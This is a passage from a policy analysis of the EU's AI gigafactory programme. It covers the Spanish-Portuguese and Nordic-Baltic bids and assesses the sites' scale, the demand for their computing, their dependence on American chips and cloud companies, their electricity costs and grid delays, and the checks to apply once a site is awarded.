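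The Portugal Brief reports that the joint bid with Portugal would add the site at Sines, where the Portuguese state development bank is steering the plan. As a Lot 2 bid, the Iberian project needs at least 100,000 units by Phase 2, including at least 75,000 at one of the two sites.

In September, Economía Digital described the Spanish side of the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Spain and Portugal still had no agreement on 21 October, according to its article *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). They had committed €200 million for the first phase, and Spain had secured another €50 million for the second, a small part of the €800 million needed to match the EU's full contribution.

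Economía Digital's *Así va la carrera europea por la gigafactoría de IA* (2026) placed Spain in Lot 1, with less money reserved for Phase 2 than any other country in that lot. That placement is probably a mistake, since €200 million is the national share for a large site and Agence Europe lists Spain in Lot 2. The partners need to settle who is in the group before bids close, because EuroHPC JU rejects a joint bid if the group changes afterwards, with narrow exceptions such as a merger.

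The Nordic-Baltic group calls itself AI Gigafactory Northern. Stan reports that Nokia would supply the network between the group's sites, while the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide platforms for training and running models. The other partners are the telecoms operator Telia and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy storage. Nscale is British, so it can be a partner but not the coordinator.

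The group has named sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia. In mid-November the partners were still planning their bid and had not chosen a location in Sweden, the fourth host country. All four countries are in Lot 1, so one site has to reach 75,000 units alone. Oulu is the most likely choice, since Finland is the only one of the four that Agence Europe lists as a full participant. The smaller sites can sell computing time to the public buyers only if they have fast fibre links to the main site and provide an essential service to it, such as backup.

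## Judging the scale, the demand and the independence from foreign suppliers

No gigafactory has results to judge yet, but the call's minimum requirements, its contract terms and the state of the market allow an estimate of whether the sites would be big enough, whether they would find customers, and how much they would reduce Europe's dependence on American companies.

### Scale

If all seven sites grow to the Phase 2 minimum and no further, together they will have 600,000 H100-equivalents (about 83,000 Vera Rubin chips) and an IT load of 930 MW. One American site, xAI's Colossus 2, already has slightly more IT power, an estimated 946 MW according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, lists the first Colossus, which opened in 2024, at 100,000 H100-equivalents and 150 MW. Those are the minimums for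 a large European site, which might reach them around 2030.

Such a site could train good models but probably not the largest. Sieker counts a model as large if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to reach, in March 2023. Assuming each H100-equivalent performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 100,000 of them would need about three days to do that many. But the number of calculations needed to train the most advanced models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continued for five years after GPT-4, the most advanced models in 2028 would need about 1.6 × 10²⁸ calculations, which would take the same site 13 years. The trend may slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for such a site to train the largest models.

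A model does not have to be the largest to be useful. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites R1, a powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that relied on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. The example is a weak defence of the gigafactories, though, because the larger AI factories already have enough chips for such a model.

The gap in spending is even wider. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). At that rate, the €30 billion meant to last the gigafactories for years equals about a month of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

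Companies based in the United States or China operate 95% of the world's commercial AI computing, according to an estimate by Hawkins and colleagues that Sieker cites. That leaves at most 5% for European companies. Europe itself hosts more than that, because American companies also build there. *Compute Forecast* uses existing and announced data centres to estimate that Europe will have 2.3 GW of AI computing by the end of 2026 and over 17 GW by 2031. This assumes that companies complete most of what they have announced. The gigafactories' 930 MW equals about 40% of the 2026 figure and 5% of the 2031 figure.

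*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. That may be true if every site has 100,000 of the newest chips, as the article assumed, but the call requires far fewer.

Von der Leyen does not present the gigafactories as sufficient. In Dublin on 13 November 2026, she said that Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026). The gigafactories' €30 billion is 6% of that. At the end of the month, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026). The gigafactories can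 contribute little to that goal at their minimum size. Their 930 MW would be 15% of the world's capacity only if the world total were 6.2 GW, and Europe alone may pass that total well before 2031.

Matilde Ciani of the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, expects Europe to fall further behind the United States and China even if the EU fully carries out its AI Continent Action Plan, according to Sonnenseite's *The mismatch between the EU’s AI ambition and its energy planning*.

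The minimum number of chips may understate the plan's size, because the minimum power suits chips like the H100, and newer chips do far more work per kilowatt. If AMD's MI455X uses 4 kW, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, 930 MW could run about 230,000 of them. That is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, more than two and a half times the minimum number of chips.

The budget also suggests larger sites. The €30 billion would buy 1.5 million H100-equivalents at €20,000 each, or about 1 million at €29,000, if all of it went on computing equipment. A consortium that has paid for a 150 MW grid connection also has good reason to use it. But EuroHPC JU accepts a lower IT load if the bidder can justify it, and the public contribution is capped. If the private money arrives and the EU pays for Phase 2, a total of 1–1.5 million H100-equivalents seems more likely than 600,000. If the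 sites stop at the Phase 1 minimum, the total is only 220,000.

Private companies are planning sites of this size in Europe without the programme. Sieker lists a French campus with 500,000 H100-equivalents that the cloud company Fluidstack announced for Mistral, France's leading AI developer. STL Partners' *The EU’s AI Gigafactory Initiative* describes another European campus that is due to have more than 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips from late 2027, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents. Together, the two would exceed the minimum for all seven gigafactories. Both the private plans and the gigafactory plans could fail, but the programme can no longer be justified on the grounds that nobody else would build at this scale in Europe.

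### Demand

Sieker's study, which the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung published in October 2025, is mainly about who would use the sites. By then, American companies had trained 28 of the 36 models above the 10²⁵ threshold, Chinese companies six, and Mistral two. Sieker also mapped existing and planned sites with more than 30,000 chips in the United States and Europe, and grouped them by customer. Some AI developers build their own sites, some rent most of a site as anchor customers, and many other users rent computing on demand. Only the leading developers had enough work to fill a very large site, and Europe had just one.

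That one developer, Mistral, is building its own data centres. Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that Mistral announced a $1.2 billion data-centre investment in Sweden in February and raised hundreds of millions for a site near Paris at the end of March. Mistral could still rent from a gigafactory, but a bidder would be unwise to count on that.

The Commission has always had other users in mind as well. Its July 2025 proposal to amend the EuroHPC law said the sites would be open to researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry across the member states. A defender of the plan quoted by Techzine argued that European industry needs computing where European law fully protects its data. Hess (2026), also of interface, compared the official descriptions of the gigafactories in slides for a talk in March and concluded that there was "no agreement on the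 purpose!"

The Commission's answer is stronger than it was in 2025 because models that reason step by step need much more computing per response, so ordinary companies can create a lot of demand through inference without ever training a model. But finding enough of these companies is difficult. If a typical industrial customer used 500 H100-equivalents around the clock, a large site at its minimum size would need 200 such customers at the same time to fill it.

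Kyosovska and Renda doubt that European companies are ready. They cite figures showing that 13.5% of EU enterprises used AI in 2024, against an EU target of 75% by 2030. Among large companies, the share was about 41%. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they don't measure how much computing each company uses. In their own analysis of patents, scientific publications, start-up investment and job vacancies, they found that most of the 13 AI factories announced before October 2025 were far from Europe's leading AI centres. A gigafactory in a similar place would have fewer customers and specialists nearby.

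Kyosovska and Renda also argue that inference needs smaller data centres close to users. This is true for a robot that has to react at once, but much less so for a chatbot or a program that reads documents, where a delay of a few hundredths of a second makes no difference. A large remote site can do that work well if its price is competitive.

The price of computing time depends heavily on how much of the site is in use. A large site needs about €310 million a year to pay for its first 40,000 H100-equivalents. Before electricity and staff, that is €0.88 per unit per hour if every unit is always rented, and €1.77 if half are idle. Sieker warns that specialised AI cloud companies (neoclouds) are often cheaper, and that overbuilding could start a price war. Some neoclouds, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a gigafactory cannot rely on its European identity to win customers from them.

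Sieker advised serving many smaller clients, offering support and software as well as chips, and requiring bidders to provide evidence of demand. The call follows much of this advice. The public buyers want managed platforms and ready-made AI tools, and bidders have to show customer interest through letters of intent, memoranda of understanding or signed contracts, as Open Future reports. A letter of intent is much weaker evidence than a signed contract, because a company can sign one to be helpful or to keep an option open, and a bank can lend little against it.

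After a site opens, outsiders may struggle to tell how heavily it is used. European monitoring rules cover data centres' energy efficiency and total electricity use but not how intensively they use their AI chips, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU for vague AI investment targets and poor monitoring of the money, as heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* reported. That audit came before the gigafactory plan, but similar failings would make it easy to declare an underused site a success.

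Demand for computing is ample outside Europe. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, blamed an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The obvious solution for a consortium that needs customers quickly is therefore to rent much of its site to an American company.

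### Independence

The call allows "global service providers", including hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to become anchor customers of a gigafactory, although its coordinator must be under EU control and its core operations must stay in the EU under European law. EuroHPC JU lets these customers run their part of the computing capacity themselves and use it to sell services to their own customers. Those services may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions, including the requirement to keep data in the EU. The passage that creates this exemption sets no maximum share for such customers.

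The site's operator must still prevent leaks and unauthorised access at the level of the shared infrastructure. It must also screen all users, including those who come through an anchor customer. Sensitive cases from third countries still go to the public governance body.

Screening controls who uses the chips, but it does not change which country's law applies to the company running the service. For example, a hospital in Madrid might use an AI service that an American cloud company runs on its part of a Spanish gigafactory. The hospital would easily pass the screening, but an American court might still be able to order the cloud company to hand over data. The Commission wants the sites to remove this kind of risk.

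Open Future objects that the customers large enough to make the sites profitable will probably include companies the EU wants to depend on less. It notes that data-centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because contracts with them bring a faster return. *The AI Gigafactory*, an account of an expert discussion, raises the similar concern that the EU could end up subsidising these companies' computing costs. That would happen only if the public contracts let the consortium rent to them more cheaply. If they pay full price, they help to finance a site that Europeans also use.

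EuroHPC JU argues that big early customers help a site open on time and cover its costs, especially in Phase 1. The consortium must then attract more European users under a plan with deadlines. In *Build, don't block*, Barczentewicz argues more broadly against strict sovereignty rules, on the grounds that the best AI computing available for rent is outside Europe. The evidence is an April 2026 ranking of cloud providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis, partly based on how reliably their systems do useful work. If the claim is right, a site that excludes foreign companies may lose expertise it needs.

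European AI companies seem to want both sovereignty and convenience. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 companies, supports the gigafactories and asks for sovereignty to be considered in choosing the winners. But Saari, one of the experts in *The AI Gigafactory*, warned that engineers at start-ups are more likely to choose a service because it is efficient and easy to use than because it is sovereign.

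EuroHPC JU's argument is weakest on contract length. Lenders prefer customers who commit for years. If a hyperscaler rents half of a site for five years from opening day, European users cannot take over that half until the chips are old and the Phase 1 public payments have ended. A two-year contract, or one that shrinks each year, would suit the promised transition far better but make the site harder to finance.

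The gigafactories' chips will be mostly American, whoever rents the computing power. Kyosovska and Renda found that Nvidia supplies the overwhelming majority of AI chips installed in Europe, and advised the EU to use several suppliers and invest in alternatives. They add that Europe is also not a significant maker of the advanced memory that AI chips need. Techzine reports that eighteen members of the European Parliament have also warned the Commission about depending on a single chip supplier.

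The letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm could give the sites more choice, but all three companies are American. A letter of intent also does not reserve chips or fix a price. If the US government restricted exports, a site could probably keep running the chips it had, but it might be unable to replace them or expand for Phase 2.

The European Commission hopes that large, predictable demand from the gigafactories will encourage European chip design. But the call only encourages bidders to consider European chips by Phase 2, if they judge the chips mature and competitive, so European chip designers have no guaranteed customer.

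The rules go further on software. Bidders are expected to have cloud and AI software under European control running by the fourth year after the site opens, with open-source components as far as possible. For a site that opens at the end of 2028, the deadline would be the end of 2032, only a year before the Phase 1 payments stop. Foreign software could therefore dominate for most of the period when the public buyers have the most influence.

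A gigafactory under these rules would give European organisations somewhere to run sensitive work under European law, provided they rent directly from the consortium or from another European company. Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers for chips, and a large American tenant could leave little capacity for the users the EU intends to serve.

### Electricity and delay

Running 930 MW all year takes about 8 TWh of electricity, which is small compared with the 98.5–168 TWh that Ciani projects for data centres under the EU's expansion plans. The problem is the load on the local grid, where an AI site of 100–300 MW has much the same effect as a heavy industrial plant, according to interface. The search for power is already pushing data centres away from cities. Sites planned for 2026–28 are on average 175 km from a major city, compared with 46 km for those completed in 2022–25, according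 to Reuters data cited in Social Europe's *Europe’s AI revolution runs on public infrastructure*.

Kyosovska and Renda found that only the AI factories in Sweden and Finland would have electricity prices comparable to those in the United States and China. Both countries are in Lot 1, so none of the three large sites will be there. Paying €50 more per MWh would cost a 150 MW site at full load about €66 million a year. A project of €4–5 billion could bear that expense, but would find it harder to compete with the neoclouds on price.

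A late grid connection would do more damage, because the chips would sit idle. The Commission wanted the sites to be operational by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026), an article on the Romanian news site HotNews. A site that opens at the end of 2028 would be about half a year late.

### Checks for an awarded site

An award will show that a bid scored well, but these facts will say more about whether the site can meet its aims:

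- Customers have signed contracts with minimum payments for most of the capacity that the public buyers do not take. The length of the largest contract matters as much as its value.
- The grid operator has agreed in writing to supply the full Phase 2 load by a fixed date, and the site has the permits it needs.
- The consortium has ordered its chips, with a stated model, number and delivery date. The order will show whether it is building to the minimum or well above it.
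- The project has reached financial close for the whole of Phase 1.
- The operator publishes how many hours of computing European organisations use, and how many of those hours they buy through a non-European cloud company.
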